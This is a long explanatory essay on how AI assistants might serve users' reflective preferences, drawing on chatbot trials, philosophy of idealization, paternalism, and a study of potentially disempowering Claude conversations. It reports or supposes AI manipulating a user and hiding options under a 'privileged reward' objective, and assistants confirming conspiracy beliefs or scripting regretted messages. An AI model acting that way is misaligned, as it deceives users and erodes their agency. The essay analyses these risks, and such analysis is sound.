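Other participants got software that let them set daily limits on their app use, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but over 12 weeks they used the apps 22 minutes a day less (about 16%). Setting a limit comes close to expressing a second-order volition, since the user expects to want more time and wants not to act on that desire. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on their model, but it implies that an assistant would usually be wrong to assume that the user would rather not be scrolling.

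### Chatbots that seek a relationship

The closest evidence about AI comes from two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned them either personal topics or British policy debates. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

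At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the cold ones.

The measures of wanting moved the other way. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster over the month. At the end, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, warmth made no significant difference to these intentions.

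Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness had gone up or down. Both rose in 45% of participants, while 23% came to want the AI more and like it less. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this second group. The estimate was one more for every 11 people when they compared warm versions discussing personal topics with cold versions discussing policy. A month with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

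This is weaker evidence than the researchers' word for the pattern, "dependency", might suggest. Sadness at a parting isn't craving, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The study fixed the length and number of sessions and paid people to attend, so participants who wanted more couldn't show it by talking more. The only test of behavior was an optional goodbye, which took a little unpaid time. After a month, 44% chose to say it, but on average the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, who could talk for longer if they chose. Those who did reported more loneliness and dependence, but this may be because lonely people talked more.

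People might also keep returning to a chatbot for reasons other than enjoyment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions draw on users' urge to look after someone as well as their need for comfort. A user who feels responsible for a companion could keep visiting after the visits become dull. Some users would endorse that motive and others would be embarrassed by it. The sadness ratings and the goodbyes don't show which users are which, so a developer would have to ask users whether they want to feel responsible for the companion, preferably before the first month as well as after it.

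Developers usually train assistants on people's reactions to single conversations, where the warm versions had their largest advantage. Attachment and the demand for future companionship peaked with a moderately warm version, not the warmest. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default to that level of warmth.

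## What would a person endorse on reflection, and is there one answer?

Before spending a month with a companion chatbot, a user can only guess whether they will want to feel responsible for it. Many other preferences also rest on guesses, and some rest on mistakes. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill abroad and craves milk. He is dehydrated, which tourists often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would help, but they don't appeal to him. Another traveler, Tad, is in the same state. Both men get the drink they want, but Tad feels better afterward because he happens to want clear fluids.

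Cases like this lead many philosophers to define a person's good by what the person would want in some improved state. They call the improvement an *idealization*. An assistant that serves reflectively endorsed preferences needs one too, because "what he would want on reflection" leaves open what he learns, how long he thinks and what else about him changes.

### Four versions of Nora

Nora is 42 and runs payroll for a county government. A friend has offered her a partnership in a furniture workshop, and she asks her AI assistant to help her turn it down. Her savings would last two years, and she could probably go back to payroll work. But when she was nine, her father lost his job and the family lost its house, and an irregular income still frightens her. She has also promised to help pay her brother's tuition until next summer. She often wishes she were bolder.

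In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Nora would repeatedly call the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect what she wants. Nobody would tell her what to value. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. He thought early deprivation often leaves people with exaggerated desires, so Nora's fear might fade as she kept picturing her savings and her chances of finding another job. She would then want to leave. If the fear survived, it would count as rational even if it did her little good.

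Railton's test uses an adviser, Nora-Plus, who knows everything about Nora and her situation and reasons perfectly from ends to means. Nora's good depends on what Nora-Plus would want Nora to want if Nora-Plus were in Nora's actual condition. This can differ from what Nora-Plus wants for herself. For example, Nora-Plus already has all the information, but she may want Nora to look for more. Nora-Plus may also have lost the fear of an irregular income. But she knows that Nora still has it and would lie awake after every slow month, so she might want Nora to stay, or to try the workshop on Saturdays.

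Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) also asks what a fully rational self would want the actual person to do. Smith later illustrated this with Watson's squash player, who has just lost and might hit the winner. If he were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand, but as he is, he should leave the court. Smith's standard is more demanding than Railton's, because a fully rational person must also work their desires into a coherent set that they can justify. He thought everyone who did this would agree on what to do in any given circumstances. If so, Nora's promise to her brother would matter to her fully rational self even if she had stopped caring about it. That self might advise her to stay until the summer and then leave.

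Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole. Applied to one person, the idea is to do what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish they were. Nora wishes she were bolder, so the AI would follow what a bolder Nora would want, which is probably to leave. With enough extra thought, she might lose interest in both jobs. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

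A developer who trains an assistant to serve "what Nora would endorse on reflection" could therefore get one that advises her to leave, to stay, or to wait until summer.

### If preferences matter, why improve them?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions the whole approach. If Nora's wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should consult wants she doesn't have. Enoch compares improving preferences to charging a watch's battery. Charging it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging would be pointless. So people who appeal to improved preferences seem to assume there is already a right answer for those preferences to track, which is what they set out to deny.

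They could answer that improved preferences better fit our judgments about particular cases. Enoch grants this, but thinks that adjusting a theory until it gives the answers we like does not justify the theory.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of finding out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between samples, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavors. These precautions improve the test even though the tester has no idea which flavor ought to win. They give the person an accurate impression of each flavor, and the result then depends on which one the person likes best. Similarly, information gives Nora an accurate impression of what each job would be like. If she dreads the workshop because she mistakenly imagines bankruptcy within a year, she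 isn't averse to the workshop as it really is.

Sobel's reply seems right, but it justifies less than some idealizations require. It supports telling Nora what the two lives would be like, but not making her bolder or her desires more coherent, unless this helps her see her options accurately. Yudkowsky's version could appeal to Nora's own wish to be bolder, but that wish is a second-order desire, so his version would still need an argument that such desires should take priority.

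Donald Hubin (1996) suggests a more cautious approach that keeps whatever the person actually wants for its own sake and corrects only their beliefs about how to get it. This works for Lonnie, who wanted to feel better all along. It also helps Nora if her real aim is to keep her house, since the assistant can show her how many mortgage payments her savings would cover. But if she wants security for its own sake, there is nothing to correct. Railton's account also has more trouble with such intrinsic interests. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on them in arguing that the account can't easily achieve all its aims.

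The debate has also continued in economics. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers several objections, including one from Sugden and his co-authors that such theories depend on an inner rational agent. A theory of this kind can arguably do without such an agent, because it depends only on how Nora's preferences would change if she knew more. That question may have a definite answer even if her preferences were not consistent beforehand.

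### Can anyone know what every life is like?

Sobel criticized idealization before he defended it. In a 1994 paper, he argued that nobody could be fully informed about all the lives open to a person, because some things can be learned only by experience. The ideal judge would have to live each life rather than rely on a description of it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument and distinguishes two ways the judge could live these lives.

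If the judge lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how the judge experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, a judge who remembers a hundred first kisses can no longer find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never been kissed. A Nora who had already spent thirty years making tables wouldn't experience the payroll office as the actual Nora does.

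The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each one properly, but might reach a different verdict in each. Nora is glad of her choice whether she stayed or left. Someone must still do what the judge was supposed to do and weigh these verdicts against each other.

Connie Rosati (1995) made a related objection. What a life is like depends partly on the personality of the person living it. Someone may thrive on long silent days at a workbench because they lack the sociability that makes an office pleasant. A single judge would need incompatible personalities to appreciate both lives from the inside.

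*Against utilitarianism* points out that these arguments require a judge who never makes a mistake, and that hardly any ethical theory could meet such a requirement. It also reports a reply from Stephen Campbell's master's thesis (2006), in which the judge compares lives two at a time and settles for a rough ranking, much as people do with ice cream. A rough ranking is enough for an assistant. Nora has two jobs to compare, and she would learn a lot from an afternoon with three furniture makers.

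The objection is more serious for the theory that the judge's verdict *makes* one life better for Nora. A defender can reasonably reply that neither life is better when well-informed verdicts conflict, but then the theory gives no guidance in many of the cases where people most want advice.

### Taking advice from a stranger

Even if the ideal judge could exist, Nora might wonder why she should listen to it. Rosati argued that acquiring so much information would change a person's character and motives, so we need a reason to treat the changed person as an authority on the original one. In a 1994 paper, Sobel went further and suggested that a fully informed self might find the actual self so pitiful that it wished her dead. Gwern rejects this as projecting human reactions onto an idealized judge, but if the judge is still supposed to be Nora, we should expect it to have some human reactions.

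Railton saw part of the problem and compared it to measurement, where an instrument can disturb what it measures. Giving people the information that would reveal their interests may change those interests, just as asking someone about a preference can change it. He concluded that we should be careful in saying what people's interests are, but need not doubt that they have any.

Railton also gave the ideal self a smaller role than critics sometimes suggest. On his account, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and what milk would do to his stomach. Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink water because of those facts, and an assistant that knows them can recommend water without imagining Lonnie-Plus. Knowing the facts helps less with Nora, because the facts about her savings and her sleep support different choices and someone has to weigh them.

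Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a limit that suits an assistant better. My informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me to have. So I must be able to come to want the thing rationally, which depends on what my informed self could reliably tell me. If Nora-Plus's reason is that the workshop has had a full order book for six years, she can tell Nora, who can check it. If her reason is that Nora would understand after ten years at a workbench, Nora has little basis for judging it, and Nora-Plus has to take that into account when advising her.

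An assistant that followed this limit would have to be able to explain its advice, so that Nora could dispute it. It would sometimes miss something good that she could appreciate only afterward. That seems reasonable when the alternative is an assistant that defers to someone Nora can't question.

### The same facts in a different order

Railton thought we could break a person's path to full information into many small steps. We often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing, as when Lonnie learns about milk, so perhaps we can add up such changes until we reach the ideal self. He noted that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and called this "a big 'if'".

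Learning the same two things in a different order can lead a person to a different decision. Suppose Nora starts out undecided, at 0, and positive numbers mean she leans toward the workshop. Visiting it is worth +4, and seeing its accounts is worth −6. Like many people, she gives only half weight to anything that goes against her current leaning. If she visits first, she goes to 4 and then, after seeing the accounts, to 4 − 3 = 1, so she leaves her job. If she sees the accounts first, she goes to −6 and then, after visiting, to −6 + 2 = −4, so she stays.

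An idealization could treat the half weighting as a bias and remove it. Nora would then reach −2 in either order and stay. But not every effect of order is clearly a bias. If she spent a month at the workshop before seeing the accounts, she might make friends there, and they might matter to her when she read the accounts. People come to care about their colleagues, towns and spouses in much this way.

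What a person would endorse on reflection may also depend on how the facts are presented. In a 1988 paper on Brandt, David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented vividly in many ways, with different effects on what people want. For example, a film of the workshop and a spreadsheet of its cash flow might both be accurate. Some vivid facts also seem irrelevant. Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who vividly pictured other people's digestion might no longer want to eat in company, but this would hardly show that they were wrong to enjoy dinner parties.

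### Who chooses how to reflect?

If different ways of reflecting give different answers, Nora could choose the way she trusts most. But Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) points out that people can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to do. They can also be wrong about it, for example by favoring a way of reflecting that would shield them from uncomfortable facts. Nora could instead reflect in whatever way her ideal self would recommend, but different ways of reflecting lead to different ideal selves, so she would still have to choose among them.

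Carlsmith imagines a novel that has no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this must decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. They now see the book as brainwashing, but after reading it they would think it had enlightened them. Adding more thought doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, one could still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a million years.

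Perhaps most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith thinks partial agreement is likely, since hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Partial agreement could be enough for many requests. Almost any reflection would lead Lonnie to put down the milk, and almost any would lead Nora to read the partnership agreement before signing it, so an assistant can give such advice with some confidence. Reasonable ways of reflecting give different answers about whether Nora should leave her job, and that disagreement is useful for her to know about.

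Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers. He sees what he would want under certain conditions as one more fact, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

Others would give the ideal self no special authority. Mark Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) defends the view that a person's good depends on their actual desires, not hypothetical ones. The case for this is especially strong when an assistant can act on someone's behalf. Suppose an excellent argument that Nora hasn't heard would persuade her to give away half her savings. An assistant that transferred the money now would be doing what she would endorse on reflection, but she would rightly call it theft.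 It should tell her the argument, if she is interested, and leave the money where it is.

Nora's predicted endorsement therefore doesn't authorize the assistant to act, but her present preferences may still not be the best guide to what is good for her. Lonnie is still wrong about the milk, and anyone who would serve only his present self has to explain why it matters to tell him.

### Making one self the judge

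In the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, idealization becomes an objective called *privileged reward*. The developers pick one cognitive state, θ*, and the AI maximizes the expected value of

R(θ*; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ*; s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

over the whole interaction, whatever state the actual person is in. Carroll and colleagues give coherent extrapolated volition as an example, along with methods that correct for cognitive biases. If θ* is the state the person started in, privileged reward is the same as initial reward.

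They see nothing wrong with this objective if the developers pick a θ* that leads the AI to behave well. But the developers can't use the model to work out which θ* that is, as Bob and Diana's matching scores showed. To choose θ* for Diana, they still have to decide which of her selves the AI should serve.

An AI pursuing this objective can also move people further from the privileged self. Suppose θ* is a bold, well-informed Nora who gives 5 points to each month at the workshop and 1 to each month at the county. Over two years, the workshop scores 120 points and the county 24, so under the objective the AI should talk Nora into leaving the county. Suppose the move makes the actual Nora more fearful, and by her own scores each month at the workshop is worth −3. Her total is −72, but the objective doesn't count it. The AI should still keep her there, and it shouldn't mention that the county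 is hiring again if that would lead her to go back. The formula gives no points for making Nora bold or well informed. The same problem arises for Derek, the reluctant poet, when his ambitious self is the privileged one.

Railton's adviser would object to this plan because she cares how the actual Nora would cope. But people in the model can't score a change in someone's state of mind, so the adviser could consider Nora's fear only if the developers also recorded its effects, such as her sleepless nights, as part of the world.

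Carroll and colleagues also limit their model to states that the person could actually reach, and they acknowledge that this may exclude the selves people aspire to. It excludes a Nora who knows everything, for example, because she will never reach that state. Including unreachable selves would require still more judgments about which of them count.

### Can a language model do the reflecting?

Since nobody can carry out an ideal reflection, an assistant would have to predict the result. Language models have made this look more feasible because they can imitate a particular person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers themselves two weeks later. In a less encouraging 2025 study, Tianyi Peng, Olivier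 Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to some 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2 on average.

Both studies tested how well a model predicts what people say now, so a good score doesn't show that it can predict what they would say after thinking hard. The benchmark by Li and colleagues comes a little closer to testing that, because it measures whether a model can infer a change of preference that the user hasn't stated. Even strong models had difficulty with it.

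A model simulating Nora's reflection might also substitute its own tendencies for hers. In the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, models were far more patient than people. If a simulated Nora who has "thought it over" puts her pension first, her choice may reflect the model's patience rather than her own.

With a simulation, a developer can run the same reflection many times, change the order of the facts and count how often the advice changes, which is impossible with a real person. But order alone can sway a small model, so a changed answer might be due to the model and not to Nora. To tell the difference, researchers would need real people facing a decision that the model can try to predict. They could record the model's prediction, give the participants the facts in different orders and a few weeks to think, and then compare the prediction with what each person concluded.

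## If the person approves afterwards, was the change acceptable?

A reasonable way to test a prediction about what people will conclude on reflection is to ask them after they have thought for a few weeks. This works less well when the change they are judging has also altered how they judge. Bob, for example, gives the conspiracy theories high scores once he has been converted, and the man with the morning news digest is happy with his crime stories.

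A *self-ratifying change* is a change of preferences that a person rejects beforehand, or would have rejected if asked, and approves of afterwards only because the change gave them the preferences they now judge it by. A man who dreads having a tooth filled and is glad of it the next day also goes from objecting to approving, but he approves because the pain has gone, which he wanted all along.

A change can be good even if it is what causes the person to approve of it. A boy may hate the piano lessons his parents make him take, come to love music through them, and later thank his parents. Approval that a change produces therefore doesn't count against the change, but it can't show that the change was good either. This matters for developers because an AI that maximized final reward would have reason to look for changes that people approve of afterward, whether or not those changes were good.

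### Being glad afterward

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel later. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She concludes that she should work because, if she does, she will be glad tomorrow. This seems sensible, but a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, yet it doesn't follow that she should have a child at 14.

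The girl's later gladness needn't involve any mistake. Harman sets aside cases where it would, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices. The young mother may accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably not wish her child away. But "I will reasonably prefer this later" doesn't imply "I should prefer it now". A similar inference may be sound for beliefs. Someone who knows that they will believe something tomorrow, on evidence at least as good as today's, arguably has reason to believe it today, because beliefs are always supposed to be true. Reasonable preferences, however, also depend on whom a person loves, and the girl doesn't yet love the child.

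Harman holds that expected gladness is usually good evidence that a choice is right, but does not make it right. Working on the paper is the better option, which is why she will be glad she did it and why she should do it. Expected gladness is no longer good evidence when it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from attachment to someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two conditions apply to much of what assistants do. Someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot will probably be glad they met it, but their attachment may explain this even if the chatbot did them no good.

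Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't always identify the better one. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will be intensely glad because she will love it, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. An assistant that favored the choice she would approve of more strongly would steer her toward having the child, even though that is the worse choice.

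Harman's most disputed example is a couple who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult he becomes. Harman thinks they should choose the implant, since deafness limits a person's life. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't accept that deafness makes a life worse, but agrees that the couple's reasoning is bad. They would also be glad if they chose the implant, so gladness doesn't favor either choice. Howard thinks people can be glad after either choice even when no love or change of identity is involved. Harman might be as glad the next day to have spent the evening with an old friend as to have worked. Howard thinks the usual mistake is to consider how someone will feel after one option but not the other.

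### Consent that comes later

Some philosophers have used later approval to justify interfering with people for their own good. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will eventually see that they were wise. He called this "future-oriented consent". In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter extended the idea beyond childhood and based her account on actual consent. As Van De Veer quotes her in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), the person may consent beforehand or afterward, and it is enough that they would be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

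Appealing to later approval is attractive because it justifies the change by the person's own will, not by someone else's idea of their good. The usual objection is that whoever interferes may also be able to produce the approval. Howard discusses a case from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers using shock therapy to convert a patient to a different philosophical belief. The psychiatrist says this is permissible because she will be glad afterwards, but the only reason he can give for her being glad is that he will have given her the treatment.

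Howard thinks that Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, many of which other people chose for us, and we can still have good reasons for holding them. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, judges later consent by how it came about. Brainwashing invalidates consent because it bypasses the person's reasoning. Brainwashing a patient into agreeing before an operation would invalidate their consent too, yet nobody concludes that consent before an operation is worthless. Chwang leaves open which other causes are acceptable, and most of the difficult cases involving assistants depend on that question. For example, the crime digest gives the man true stories to reason about but leaves others out.

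Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner may be glad it happened and still demand payment for the bag. Someone who consents gives up that complaint, and may do so without being glad. If an assistant hid a job advertisement from a user, she might be happy a year later that she had stayed in her job. She could still object to what the assistant did, and asking how satisfied she was with her job wouldn't reveal that objection.

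Later consent may not be necessary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. If the man on Mill's unsafe bridge later condemns the bystander who pulled him back, the rescue was still justified, as long as the bystander didn't know he would object. But pulling him back a second time would be wrong. An assistant could treat the sleepless user who wanted flights to Iceland similarly. If he says a month later that he would rather have had the flights, the assistant has a reason to act differently next time, even if it was right to delay that night.

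### How much does approval show?

Anyone who relies on later approval must act on a prediction of it, and even a correct prediction may be weak evidence that the change is good. Suppose a change is as likely to be good as bad, and 90% of people approve after a good change and 80% after a bad one. If 100 people have a good change and 100 have a bad one, 170 approve, and 90 of those, or 53%, had a good change. Knowing that someone approves therefore raises the probability that their change was good only from 50% to 53%. If just 30% of people approved after a bad change, 90 of 120 approvals, or 75%, would follow a good one.

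Regret can be stronger evidence than approval. Suppose everyone who doesn't approve regrets the change. In the first case, 10 people regret a good change and 20 regret a bad one, so the chance that a regretted change was good is 10 in 30, or 33%. Approval raised the chance by 3 points, while regret lowers it by 17.

| Approve after a good change | Approve after a bad change | Chance it was good if the person approves | Chance it was good if the person regrets it |
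|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Regret is more informative here because it is rarer. When few people approve of either good or bad changes, approval is more informative. If 20% approved after a good change and 5% after a bad one, approval would raise the chance that the change was good to 80%, while regret would lower it only to 46%. If people are as likely to approve after a bad change as after a good one, as in the last row of the table, neither approval nor regret is evidence of whether the change was good.

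Asking the same person ten times doesn't help much, since whatever produced the first answer will probably produce the other nine. Asking a thousand people helps more, because a developer could then easily distinguish a change that 90% of people approve of from one that 80% approve of. But the developer would still need to know which approval rate goes with good changes, and no amount of approval data can show that.

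Later approval is also weaker evidence when an AI chooses changes for the approval they will get. Suppose good changes win approval from 90% of people and most bad ones from 30%, but a few bad ones win it from 95%. Among changes that happen for other reasons, approval is a decent sign that a change was good. But an AI that searched for the changes with the highest approval would find the few bad ones that 95% of people approve of.

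### People approve of what they think they chose

Kanwal and Tran report that people value an option more after choosing it. Their claim rests on a series of experiments that began with Jack Brehm in 1956. He had women rate household products such as toasters, choose one of two to take home, and then rate the products again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one.

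Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out that the gap between people's ratings of two products could widen after they chose one, even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 5, but her ratings vary a little each time, and at first she happens to give both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. Her second ratings will, on average, be 6 and 5, so the gap grows from 0 to 1 without any change in what she likes. Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The gap widened for them too, though their choice could not have caused it.

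Later experiments removed this problem. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between vacation destinations that they believed a computer was flashing too briefly to see. The computer actually showed only nonsense, so the choices couldn't reveal any existing preference. Participants still rated a destination higher after they thought they had picked it, but not when the computer had picked it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that controlled for the problem and found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the early experiments suggested.

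In experiments on *choice blindness*, people approve of a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26% even when it included those who said afterward that they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected.

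A similar trick works with political opinions, which matter more than judgments of attractiveness. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people about political issues and secretly reversed some of their answers. The participants corrected about half of the reversals. When the researchers asked again later in the session, the participants' opinions had moved toward the false answers, and they were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people whom the researchers had asked to give arguments for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people found the same pattern.

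An assistant with long-term memory could have this effect by accident. If it wrongly records that a user dislikes flying and reminds them of this whenever they plan a trip, the user may accept the record, give reasons for it and partly come to believe it. Asking whether the record is correct may not reveal the error, since people in Strandberg's experiment failed to notice about half of the reversals of their own answers. Asking what the user prefers before showing them the record would be a better check.

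### What patients say about being forced into hospital

Psychiatry has some of the best evidence on how people later judge something done to them against their will. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) interviewed 2,326 people in 11 European countries within a week of their involuntary admission to hospital. Three months later, the researchers reached 1,613 of these patients. The share who thought the admission was right ranged from 46% to 86%, depending on the country. In an earlier study in England, Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed 778 patients and reached about half of them a year later. Only 40% of those reached thought the admission was justified.

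These figures are evidence against the cynical view that people will come to approve of anything done to them. They also make Dworkin's wager look risky for adults, since the person who interferes would often lose it. But they don't show which admissions were right. Some patients may have approved because treatment restored their judgment, and others because it wore them down. Patients who couldn't be reached may also have had different views.

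William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients in the United States within two days of admission, and 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had first said that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% later said that they had needed it. Only 5% of the others changed their minds in the opposite direction. Yet patients who had felt coerced still felt that way, and they generally weren't grateful, even when they now thought that they had needed the hospital. A single question about approval would not have distinguished accepting the outcome from accepting the treatment that led to it.

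### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI users on this question. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could be disempowering because they might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

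Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations could distort a user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on value judgments that weren't their own. Ratings stayed favorable when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them.

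Summaries of about 50 cases of each kind show the same contrast. Some users sent partners, relatives and people they were dating messages that Claude had written or coached. They often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some of them ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of these users continued to express belief in the conspiracies and expressed no regret, even though the consequences included lost money and legal trouble.

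Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognized actions that went against a user's values partly by the user's expressions of regret, so regret was bound to be common in these cases and low ratings were likely. They recognized false beliefs by signs that don't require regret, such as the user acting on the belief. The study also couldn't count users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

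The contrast is still what one would expect. Someone who sends a cold message to a sister they love still has the values that tell them it was wrong. But if they come to believe that she is spying on them, they have lost part of what they would need to see the mistake, and whatever they do about it seems justified to them. Training on hindsight ratings might therefore teach an assistant not to write the cold message, but it would still reward the assistant for confirming the suspicion.

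Sharma and colleagues think the high ratings may show a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the scripts and verdicts they got.

### Should both selves have to approve?

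The simplest fix is to require approval from both the earlier and the later self. This rules out Bob's conversion and the version of Alice's story in which her assistant soothes her until she is content to eat badly. But it gives a veto to whoever the person happens to be at the start, which brings back the lock-in of initial reward. If Bob starts as a believer, his assistant isn't allowed to help him stop believing, and nobody is allowed to make the boy take piano lessons.

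The veto is easier to defend if it covers methods rather than results. An assistant could ask a user which kinds of influence they accept, such as reminders, counterarguments or encouragement, without asking them to approve every resulting opinion in advance. Diana might agree to nudges on a day when she has energy. Bob, as a believer, might agree to hear objections as long as the assistant told him where they came from. Neither could complain later that the assistant had secretly influenced them. But agreeing to a method doesn't guarantee a good result, and a user can't foresee what a year of daily encouragement will do.

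Howard proposes that an action on someone's behalf is justified, other things being equal, if they would both reasonably be glad of it and reasonably have regretted its absence. Piano lessons often pass this test, since many adults who never learned an instrument wish they had. The crime digest fails, because a man who had received ordinary news all year would hardly wish that someone had made him care about little except crime. A developer could collect this kind of evidence by asking a feature's users whether they are glad of it and asking people who never had it whether they wish they had.

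The comparison can be unreliable because people who never took up music may not know what they missed. Harman also leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was the best one, in which case even the double test would sometimes give the wrong answer. The comparison also often fails to favor either option. Howard accepts, for example, that a deaf child would reasonably be glad of either decision about the implant, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

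Gladness can also be a way of coping. Howard retells a story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and who blessed his father for it. The injury left him with few other ways to live, so he may have persuaded himself that he didn't want them. Even if the father sincerely thought that clowning was the best life, he had reason to discount his son's future gratitude. An assistant should be similarly suspicious of approval from a user who has few alternatives left, such as someone who praises a companion chatbot after losing touch with their friends.

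### Looking at how the change came about

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed judging a desire by how it developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Their reflection must also be free of self-deception and of influences that keep them from thinking clearly about themselves. So a desire produced by hypnosis or indoctrination doesn't count as the person's own merely because they are content with it.

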